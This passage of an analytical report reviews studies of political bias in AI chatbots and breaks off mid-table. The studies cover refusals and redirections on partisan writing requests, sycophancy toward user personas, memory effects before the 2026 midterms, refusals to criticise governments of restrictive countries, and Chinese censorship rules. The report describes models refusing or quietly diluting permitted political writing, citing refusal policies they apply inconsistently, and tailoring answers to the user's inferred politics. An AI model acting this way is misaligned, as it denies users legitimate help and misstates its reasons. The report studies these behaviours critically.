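The finding on refusals is also narrow. OpenAI counts a refusal as biased only if its Model Spec provides no valid justification for it, so a refusal that followed a rule in the Model Spec would not count even if the rule itself were lopsided. The test also uses questions, which a model can answer by describing several views, so it shows little about whether the model will write a one-sided speech for either party.

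OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, and most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics. If one response in every 1,000 dealt with a politically slanted question, almost 10% of those responses could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

### A recent comparison by side

The clearest recent figures by side come from Phan and colleagues, who needed examples of subtly slanted writing to train a more balanced model. They instructed four models to describe each of roughly 500 political topics twice, once with a hidden left-wing slant and once with a hidden right-wing slant. A grading model then recorded whether each text took the requested slant. It put refusals and texts that leaned the opposite way in the same category.

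Claude Opus 4.7 had no such failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each failed on 0.2% of the left-wing requests, or about one topic, and on none of the right-wing requests. GPT-5.5 failed on 1.9% of the right-wing requests and none of the left-wing ones. Its failures were mostly on race and identity, the topics that rules against hateful content cover most directly.

A rate of 1.9% is about nine topics, and all nine failures fell on the same side. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side, this would happen about 0.4% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The gap is still tiny, and it concerns requests for covert spin, which a model might reasonably decline.

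GPT-5.5 had a much bigger problem that affected both sides. In 55% of its pairs, the grader found little or no difference between the left-wing and right-wing texts, compared with less than 3% for each of the other models. In these pairs, GPT-5.5 seems to have written the texts but left out most of the requested slant. An audit that counted only refusals would have classed nearly all of these responses as successes.

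### Redirection in social media posts

Greene and Shapiro's chapter of the 2025 review by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues measured redirection directly. Their 264 questions came from a random sample of 50 headlines published between 1 and 19 June 2025. The headlines came from 30 popular news sites, from NPR and the Washington Post to Breitbart and Infowars. For each question, the four chatbots wrote a direct answer of "yes", a direct answer of "no", and a social media post based on the arguments for each.

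None of the models refused. This table shows how often each one argued the opposite of what the prompt requested:

| Model | Direct "yes" | Direct "no" | "Yes" post | "No" post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 3% | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8% | 4% | 13% | 22% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were able to argue for "no" in about 95% of their direct answers, but did so much less reliably in social media posts on the same questions. Training may have made them more cautious about social media content because it resembles the material used in influence campaigns. Another possible explanation is that the instruction for the posts was more roundabout, and the two models sometimes misinterpreted it. Gemini and Grok followed the same instruction almost every time, so it was possible to understand, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3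 may have been worse at interpreting it.

Redirection rates varied widely by topic. For posts arguing "no", GPT-4o redirected four of five questions about free speech and three of five about public funding. DeepSeek V3 redirected three of five on public funding and 17 of 34 on violence and harm. For posts arguing "yes", GPT-4o redirected six of 11 on campaign finance, and DeepSeek V3 redirected five of 11 on terrorism and six of 21 on military and foreign policy.

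Most of these counts are too small to support conclusions about a topic. If the questions were independent, four redirections out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. They aren't independent, which makes the rate even less certain. Each headline produced between four and eight questions, so a topic with five questions must come from a single headline. The result for "free speech" seems to rest on one story about academics' online comments. Greene and Shapiro conclude that GPT-4o almost always redirects posts against free speech principles, but their evidence shows only that it usually did so for that story.

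### Do the redirections favour one side?

Greene and Shapiro published six examples from the topics with the most redirection. They didn't classify the redirections as left-wing or right-wing, so the last column here assigns each example to a side according to the usual positions in American politics at the time.

| Position requested | Model | Position the model argued | Side helped |
|---|---|---|---|
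| Suspending a professor for comments on Gaza does not infringe academic freedom | GPT-4o | It does | Left |
| Public broadcasting should lose its $1.1 billion in funding | DeepSeek V3 | It should keep the money | Left |
| Elon Musk should face serious consequences if he funds Democrats | GPT-4o | He may support any party | Left |
| The Free Palestine Movement's ideology endangers the public | DeepSeek V3 | The movement stands for justice | Left |
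| Event organisers needn't always put safety first | DeepSeek V3 | They should | Neither |
| China is helping to destabilise the Middle East | DeepSeek V3 | China promotes peace | Neither |

Four examples help the left and none help the right. This is suggestive, but if each of the four were equally likely to help either side, all would help the same side one time in eight. The examples also aren't a random sample, and two are debatable. Someone could defend Musk's right to fund Democrats, or a professor's right to speak, because they believe in free expression and would defend conservatives too.

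Other results in the study don't fit a simple pattern of favouring the left. All four models wrote posts in favour of sending the National Guard to stop riots in California, a position associated with the Trump administration. All four also redirected some requests that asked them to play down the need for evidence before linking political leaders to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Redirecting those requests protects accused politicians from either party.

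The wording of the questions may have caused some of the apparent lean. "Yes" is the easier answer to many of the published questions, such as whether it is important for organisers to prioritise safety at all times. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 turned "no" posts into "yes" posts about twice as often as the reverse, as we would expect if they favoured the easier answer. The news may also have contributed, because Republicans controlled the White House in June 2025, and a question about whether a dismissal or a funding cut would do harm often invited criticism of a Republican policy.

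A better test would ask each question in both directions. If GPT-4o defends the professor when asked whether the suspension infringes academic freedom, it should also defend him when asked whether the university was right to suspend him. If its position changes with the question, the wording caused the change, not a preference for one side. Greene and Shapiro list sensitivity to wording as a subject for future work. They also published the 264 questions, so other researchers could label which side each answer favours and calculate the redirection rate for each side.

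The study shows that two of the four models often redirected requests, but it does not show that they redirected one party's requests more. It covers only the models' programming interfaces, and the apps that most people use may behave differently.

### Uneven explanations

A model can also treat two sides differently when it is asked to explain a situation rather than argue a position. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) examines whom models blame and whose complaints they treat as reasonable. In one pair of prompts, colleagues repeatedly interrupt an employee in meetings, and only the employee's race changes, from Black to white. A model might attribute the interruptions to unfair treatment when the employee is Black and to the employee's own manner when the employee is white, without saying anything hateful about either.

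The difference could reflect prejudice or real differences in how people treat the two employees. To separate these possibilities, Han wrote more versions of each scenario. Some replaced the racial labels with a description of the employee's position, such as having less authority by default. Others kept the labels but added evidence for or against a particular explanation. If the difference disappears when the evidence is the same, the model was probably relying on assumptions about the group's circumstances, and the label alone is a less likely cause.

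The test covered 32 scenarios. For GPT-5.1, differences that appeared with the labels looked less stable in 12 scenarios once Han considered the other versions, while the interpretation of the other 20 didn't change. Results for the smaller GPT-5 mini were similar, with differences looking less stable in 11 scenarios and no change in interpretation for 21. Simply swapping labels would therefore have overstated the evidence in about a third of the scenarios.

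The measurements also depended heavily on the grader's instructions. For the same GPT-5.1 responses, the average difference between the labelled versions was 0.94, 0.66 and 0.34 under three scoring methods. When a second person read 20 selected cases, eight readings held up well and six did not. In the remaining six, the main problem was that the scores did not reflect patterns that were clear to a reader.

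This study bears only indirectly on harm rules. Han says it isn't an audit of political ideology, and it didn't test whether a safety rule caused any of the differences. It is more useful as a warning about method. Auditors can usually agree on whether a model refused, but they find it much harder to agree on whether an explanation was fair, so claims of subtle bias need stronger checks than claims about refusals.

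### Has unequal treatment become subtler?

Chatbots still refuse some political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice service, to 72 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 83.6% of them. On Swiss referendums, Gemini refused to say how it would vote 98% of the time when given a brief prompt in German, but only 13% when the prompt included full background information. These were requests for the model's own position, which a developer might want it to withhold from everyone.

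Models are much more willing to help with a task than to pass judgement. Phan and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked for both praise and criticism of each subject. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% for helpfulness when told to argue that a subject was good or bad, but 39% when told to say how good or bad it was. A test of only essay requests would therefore suggest that Opus 4.7 rarely holds back.

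Phan and colleagues also ran these prompts on older models, which allows a fairer comparison over time than setting DisElect's disinformation requests beside Anthropic's essays. They scored each response for helpfulness, and each pair for how evenly the model presented the two subjects:

| Model | Helpfulness | Balance in presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 39.3% |
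| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% |

The Claude results fit the idea that unequal treatment has moved from refusals into the wording of answers. Claude 3 Opus often gave little help with either subject, which left less room for uneven wording. Opus 4.7 helped far more, but its presentation was less balanced. The OpenAI results don't fit this idea, because GPT-5.5 was both more helpful and more balanced than GPT-4.

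The balance scores should be read with some caution because they depend on which model grades the responses. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 27% to 42% across four graders. Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. One pairs the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and a model that applied a rule against hateful content evenly might still be less likely to praise Fuentes.

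Redirection is not a new replacement for refusal, since it already made up a third of what Reuter and Schulze counted as refusals in 2023, before most auditors were looking for it. Outright refusals of political writing tasks now seem uncommon in the leading models, so a larger share of the remaining unevenness is in redirected, diluted or less persuasive responses. These responses haven't necessarily become more frequent, and they may not consistently disadvantage the same side as the refusals in DisElect did.

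## Does the treatment depend on who is asking?

Most of the audits described so far gave the model no information about the user. Real users often reveal something about themselves, and ChatGPT can also draw on their earlier conversations. If a model's refusals depend on that information, an audit with an anonymous user measures only one of many possible refusal gaps.

### Invented biographies

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) ran the first detailed test in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. In June 2024 they sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model free ChatGPT users had at the time. In each conversation, an invented user gave a short biography and then made a sensitive request. Unlike the personas in the DisElect test, these biographies described the person asking.

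The political requests covered 15 divisive issues, including guns, abortion and climate change, with 30 requests from each side. Most demanded something radical, such as arming all teachers or disarming all police officers. GPT-4o labelled the responses and counted a change of subject as a refusal, so the refusal rates include redirections:

| | Conservative persona | Liberal persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
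| Conservative requests | 44% | 76% | 60% |
| Liberal requests | 68% | 40% | 54% |

Averaged over the two personas, GPT-3.5 refused conservative requests 6 points more often than liberal ones. But it refused conservative requests 32 points more often when the user was liberal than when the user was conservative, and liberal requests 28 points more often when the user was conservative. Whether the user's politics matched the request therefore mattered about five times as much as which side the request was on.

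An auditor who used only the liberal persona would have found a 36-point gap against conservative requests, while one who used only the conservative persona would have found a 24-point gap against liberal requests. The 6-point average gap is also less certain than it looks, because the requests weren't matched pairs and the conservative ones may have been more extreme.

The effect was larger for some individual requests. GPT-3.5 never refused to write the plan for arming teachers in 50 attempts with conservative personas, but refused in 37 of 50 with liberal ones. It refused to propose mandatory climate activism in schools 49 times with conservative personas and nine times with liberal ones.

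Li and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt their answers to the user's views. As a result, models refused conservatives and liberals at similar rates, 44% and 40%, when they asked for help with their own side's arguments. Sycophancy most hurts people who want help with the other side's arguments, such as a liberal student preparing for a debate.

The rates overstate how much personas affect political requests in general, because Li and colleagues dropped any request that GPT-3.5 had refused for all or none of 22 trial personas. A persona's stated politics made no significant difference to the average refusal rate for 45 requests on other sensitive subjects, such as fake accounts and extreme dieting (p = 0.18).

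### Politics inferred from age, race and football

Li and colleagues also tested biographies that gave the user's age, gender, ethnicity or favourite National Football League (NFL) team, but not their politics. They devised a measure called guardrail conservatism to find out whether GPT-3.5 treated these users like conservatives or like liberals.

For each persona *q*, they listed its refusal rate on every request, both political and non-political. Call this list *r*(*q*). They averaged the lists of the openly conservative personas to get *r*(C), and those of the openly liberal personas to get *r*(L). The score for a group of personas is then

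average over *q* of [ρ(*r*(*q*), *r*(C)) − ρ(*r*(*q*), *r*(L))]

where ρ is the correlation between two lists. If a persona's refusals had a correlation of 0.5 with the conservative list and 0.7 with the liberal one, it would score −0.2, meaning that GPT-3.5 treated it more like a liberal. Correlation compares the pattern of refusals and ignores their overall level. A persona that met 10 points more refusals on every request would get the same score.

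The scores followed American voting patterns. Of the three age groups, teenagers scored as the most liberal and people aged 55 to 64 as the most conservative. GPT-3.5 treated men as more conservative than women. Of the four ethnic groups, it treated white personas as the most conservative and Black personas as the most liberal. Among the five Latino personas, the Cuban American one scored −0.05 and the others between −0.21 and −0.28. This fits the Republican lean of Cuban Americans, but the comparison relies on a single biography.

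The pattern was similar for football fans. The more Republican a team's real supporters were, the more GPT-3.5 treated its fans as conservatives. The correlation was 0.42, so the supporters' politics accounted for about 18% of the variation between teams.

Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers were refused most often for every type of request. Compared with fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, they were refused about 10 percentage points more often on left-leaning requests and 7 points more often on right-leaning ones. The fans' presumed politics can't explain this, because Chargers fans were refused more on both kinds of request. Some of the difference may be chance, because comparing the extremes among 32 teams tends to exaggerate differences.

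The wording of the biographies could also affect the results. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of political requests didn't differ significantly between the sets, but refusals of other sensitive requests did. This makes the political results more trustworthy than the finding that female and Asian American personas were refused more often when asking for sensitive information. GPT-3.5 also wrote the biographies, and it mentioned gender explicitly for women but not for men, so the personas reflect the model's own stereotypes as well as the groups they were meant to represent.

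GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *Framing the Narrative* found that the persona's ideology also affected refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, but that is a small model.

### What models assume about an auditor

Even when a test leaves out the biography, a model may respond as if a particular kind of person were asking, so the test isn't necessarily neutral. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* examines this possibility for political opinions, using April 2026 tests of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

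The study tested six models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The survey questions made it possible to compare each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. All six models leaned left on all three sets when the prompt contained no information about the user.

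The researchers then put a single sentence before each question. One version read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another substituted "progressive Democrat", and a third introduced the user as a university researcher who audits AI. On the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, the results were:

| Stated user | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
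|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of no stated user |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The paper summarises the imbalance as 8 to 1. On average, the conservative sentence moved the models' answers 0.081 closer to Republicans' answers, and the progressive sentence moved them 0.010 closer to Democrats'. Both figures are reductions in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution of answers would have to move, and how far, to match another.

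We can be confident about the direction of the imbalance, because it appeared in every model, but not about its size. The ratio is unstable because it divides by the progressive sentence's effect, which can be close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs on a closely related measure, that effect was zero, which would make the ratio infinite. The table, which gives the shifts in points, shows a much milder imbalance. The conservative sentence moved the models by 28 to 62 points, and the progressive one by 10 to 17. Part of the imbalance must also be a ceiling effect, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left.

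The paper argues that a standard audit partly measures what the model assumes about the auditor. When the researchers asked the models to describe who was probably asking, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on 30 especially partisan questions. The models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when no user was described, 87% when the user was the progressive Democrat, and 19% when the user was the conservative Republican. If models assume the auditor leans left and try to please that person, an apparent test of their default opinions will also reflect this attempt to please.

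Other results in the paper suggest that the assumption explains only a small part of the left lean. When the models rated the likely asker from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint. When the researchers introduced the user as "an ordinary American answering a survey", the answers moved 0.035 away from Democrats', compared with 0.469 on the same questions when the user was introduced as a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mostly because they imagined a left-leaning academic was asking, introducing the user as an ordinary American should have removed more of the lean.

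A model may also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" partly as a request for a conservative Republican's view. The researchers accept that this probably contributes, but doubt that it explains everything. They also accept that the models lean left under ordinary test conditions.

### Does this extend to refusals?

The study did not measure refusals. The models had to choose between fixed answers, and the researchers excluded the 5.5% to 6.8% of responses that they could not read as a choice, which would have included any refusals. The 8-to-1 ratio therefore can't be applied to refusals. The GPT-3.5 results show no sign of a similar imbalance, since changing the persona had nearly the same effect on both sides' requests.

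Still, a model's assumption about the user could distort a refusal audit in the same way. An ordinary audit using Li and colleagues' requests could have found a large gap in either direction, depending on whether GPT-3.5 treated an anonymous user like the liberal persona or the conservative one. The auditor would have had no reason to suspect that the result depended on the user.

Running each pair of opposing requests with no stated user, a liberal user and a conservative user would show how a model's treatment of an anonymous user compares with its treatment of the other two. Stating the user's politics would probably affect refusals less in the newest models, which refuse few political writing tasks. A model could still write a weaker essay when the user seems likely to dislike it, so the test should also score the quality of the responses.

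### Stated identity and dialect

People rarely begin a conversation by stating their race or party, but their writing may reveal it, and a model might respond differently to that. Haq and Saldías compared stated identity with dialect by asking models to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia on politics, religion, race and gender. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

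Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse a Singaporean. When dialect was the only clue, refusal rates for African American English and standard English were nearly the same.

Haq and Saldías call the lower refusal rates with dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets past the model's safeguards. Their counts support a simpler explanation for African American English. Adding any biography seems to have caused most of the evasions, and writing in the dialect did not reduce them below the standard-English level. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, and 848 times in total with the white and Singaporean biographies. It evaded 116 times when the instruction was in African American English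 and 95 times when it was in standard English with no biography. Singaporean English did reduce evasions, to 16, but the study used only one sentence per dialect, so the wording of that sentence might be responsible.

The study is also weak evidence about harm rules because evasions such as asking for the full prompt suggest confusion over an unfinished sentence more than a judgement that the content was harmful. The user who claimed to be white received 15 of the 38 explicit refusals, more than any other user. Responses did vary with the user's stated race, but a racial gap in unhelpful responses can arise without any safety rule.

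### Real accounts before the 2026 midterms

A one-sentence persona is a poor substitute for the information a chatbot can store about a user over months of conversation. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, the feature that stores details from earlier conversations. ChatGPT had created most of the entries without being asked, and many contained personal or psychological information.

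Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested the effect of this memory with 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, and *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents the preliminary results. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, participants installed a browser extension that put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. It asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote.

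Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 graded each answer on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which used memory. A grader with a constant political lean would shift the scores of answers with and without memory equally, so comparing the two largely removes the problem of grader bias.

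To allow for random variation, the researchers compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers in the same setting. Memory increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The answers also moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Slant changed most on questions about the news.

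These averages are small, but some individual changes were large. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio asked a similar question about prescription drug costs, and the score moved from −1.5 to 0. Only two of the 576 answers to questions about voting made an explicit recommendation, both with memory on.

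The answers seem to have changed mostly in what they emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026).

The audit measured slant and did not compare refusals of opposing requests. It also measured the effect of memory, which is only part of the effect of a user's identity. ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so two users' answers could differ by more than the memory effect.

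### Personas or real accounts?

The GPT-3.5 experiment found a 30-point effect and the Princeton audit found a very small one, but the studies differ too much to show that models have become less sensitive to the user. The experiment counted refusals of radical requests selected because they drew inconsistent treatment, while the audit graded the slant of answers to ordinary election questions. The experiment's personas also stated their politics outright, whereas many of the real accounts in the audit may have contained few political clues.

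With personas, an auditor can change one detail, keep the request the same and repeat the test thousands of times. This shows that a clue can affect a model, but it exaggerates the everyday effect if real users seldom give such strong clues. Tests on real accounts show what happens to actual users, and turning memory on and off isolates its effect within each account. But it is hard to tell which remembered detail made the difference, since one user's memory may include a job, a religion and several political arguments.

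An auditor can also test personalisation features directly. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, investigated how custom instructions and memory alter ChatGPT's responses, taking political orientation into account. In a similar design, an auditor could give otherwise identical accounts different political histories and then send them the same paired prompts. This would keep much of the control of a persona test while giving the model information about the user in a more natural way.

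Field research on this question is at an early stage. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that a separate team, including the political scientist Adam Berinsky, thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias in chatbots. Refusals will be especially hard to study in real accounts because they are now uncommon. An auditor would need about 1,100 independent requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4% when the user and the request are on opposite sides. Several requests from the same account are not fully independent, so the study would probably need many more than 160 participants.

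## Are some governments shielded from criticism more than others?

Several widely used models, including American ones, are more likely to criticise governments that tolerate dissent than governments that punish it. The main evidence is the Oversight Board's July 2026 study. Chinese models shield the Chinese government from criticism far more strongly, but Chinese law requires their developers to restrict political content.

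### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026 the Board put seven requests about leaders and institutions to ten models from six companies. Two were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against them and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

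The targets came from ten jurisdictions. The Board classed five as restrictive because they actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five as permissive because they have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each jurisdiction had four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The Board sent each request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses.

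Models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. These rates include some redirections, because the Board also counted neutral or flattering flyers as refusals. Its automated labels matched human judgement on 97% of a test sample.

After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27). The interval is wide partly because the thousands of responses concern only ten places. These places also differ in more than their laws. For example, training data probably contains far more English-language mockery of British politicians than of Cambodian ones.

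### Results by model

The average conceals large differences between models. The Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
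| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was cautious, but about equally so for permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast fulfilled every request. Google's other Gemini model refused 30% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions, a difference that a company-wide policy can't easily explain. Claude Opus 4.1, which is not in the table, refused about 55% of requests even for permissive jurisdictions and accounted for roughly two-fifths of all refusals in that group.

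Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest gap in the table, at 43 points, although it did well on Anthropic's paired requests, which mostly concern American issues. A model can evidently treat American liberals and conservatives similarly and still treat foreign governments very differently.

Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, which could raise doubts about how the Board treated Meta's model, Llama 4 Maverick. The published results don't suggest favouritism, since Maverick had one of the larger gaps.

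### One policy, different leaders

Many of the refusals cited general policies that the model did not follow elsewhere. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, it said that its policy "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The table shows how many of five flyer requests three models refused for each named leader:

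| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
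| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni (Cambodia) | not reported | 5 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro likewise refused to criticise Xi on the grounds that it did not produce "content that attacks or critiques specific world leaders", but it criticised six of the other leaders every time. A rule against criticising monarchs wouldn't explain the results either, because all three models criticised King Charles.

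In other refusals, the models described the harm in broad terms. Claude Opus 4.1 warned that a flyer against the Chinese government "could be inflammatory or escalate tension", and DeepSeek-R1 warned that one could "incite discord". Llama 4 Maverick called criticism of King Sihamoni "risky and potentially harmful". A good protest flyer against any leader is somewhat inflammatory, so a model could use these terms to justify refusing all such requests or none. Opus 4.1 also gave similar reasons for refusing requests about permissive jurisdictions, but Llama 4 Maverick refused none of those requests.

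A third group of refusals cited specific laws. Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. Such a law is much narrower than a ban on "harmful" content, but it doesn't apply to someone writing a flyer in Australia. The explanations users received may not be the actual reasons the models refused.

### Are clearer rules applied more evenly?

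The gap appeared only in requests for critical material. Models refused 41% of opinion requests for each group of jurisdictions. They refused more than 90% of requests involving violence for each group, and the two-point difference between the groups could be chance.

Models may apply clear rules more evenly than vague ones. "Don't endorse violence against officials" and "don't take sides on political leaders" leave less to interpretation than "don't be inflammatory". The results fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it.

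The models complied with only about 7% of the violent requests, which left little room for a gap between jurisdictions. Even if all of those requests had concerned one group of jurisdictions, the gap would have been only about 14 points, compared with 20 for flyers and limericks. Only two models complied with violent requests often enough to make the comparison informative. Gemini 3 Flash refused 72% of them and showed no meaningful gap. Grok 4 Fast applied the supposedly clearer rule on violence less evenly than the one on flyers and limericks, where it showed no gap. It refused 89% of violent requests for restrictive jurisdictions but only 61% for permissive ones.

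The opinion requests are a better test because models refused 41% of them, which is often enough for a gap between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions to show. The average refusal rate was the same for both groups, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more often when asked about permissive jurisdictions, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more often when asked about restrictive ones. When models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones.

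The requests also differ in kind. An opinion on whether a king has done a good job is a sentence or two for the user to read, while a flyer is meant to be handed out in the street. That difference, as well as the clarity of a rule, could explain different treatment.

### Could the refusals protect protesters?

The innocent explanation for the gap is that protesting is more dangerous in some countries. The Board's flyer prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the jurisdiction. If the protest is in Thailand, a model may reasonably assume that somebody will hand out the flyer there and could be imprisoned for it. The Board emphasises that it sent the requests from Australia, but the prompts didn't mention this.

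Some of the results fit this explanation. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and several refusals mentioned putting people at risk. In the opinions, the model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 responses that said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, compared with 12% of the equivalent responses about permissive governments.

Turkey and Taiwan do not fit well with the pattern of models refusing more often to criticise governments that restrict criticism. Turkey punishes criticism of its leaders, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdogan. Taiwan protects free speech strongly, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. The New Humanitarian lists the four with higher rates as China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, which means Turkey's rate was lower than Taiwan's. Averaging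 the Board's figures across the ten models gives a refusal rate of about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Models may treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of its dispute with China, but the Board did not test this.

The danger to protesters also can't justify the claim that a model never criticises any world leader. If a protester's safety is the concern, the model could state that concern, or write the flyer and add a warning about local law. Refusing outright also denies help to an exile who wants to demonstrate outside an embassy in a free country.

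A more tightly controlled experiment gives the danger explanation more support. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. One version might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two invented cities. Half the requests were for help organising other people, such as a petition campaign, and half were for help expressing an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. These are the refusal rates in English for four models from each country:

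| Models | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Almost all of the American models' refusals concerned organising in China. The published estimates imply that these models refused roughly two-thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government, about a quarter of requests to organise in support of it, and hardly any requests to express an opinion for or against it. This looks more like caution about activities that could get someone arrested than simple reluctance to criticise China, which should have led to more refusals of the opinion requests. However, such caution explains the refusals of pro-government organising less well.

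This experiment covers only one restrictive country, and opinion pieces differ from the Board's flyers. Concern for protesters may therefore explain much of the American models' behaviour on China, but it may not explain why Gemini 3 Pro and Llama protect the king of Cambodia and not the president of Turkey.

### Models built under Chinese law

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires adherence to socialist values and prohibits content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity and social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, audits how models answer politically sensitive questions.

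Technical standards make these duties more specific. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, to pass the assessment a service must correctly refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a bank of those it should not answer.

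To find out how such models behave, Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, human rights reports, and Wikipedia pages that it had blocked. For most models, the researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations. These were the refusal rates in Chinese:

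| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
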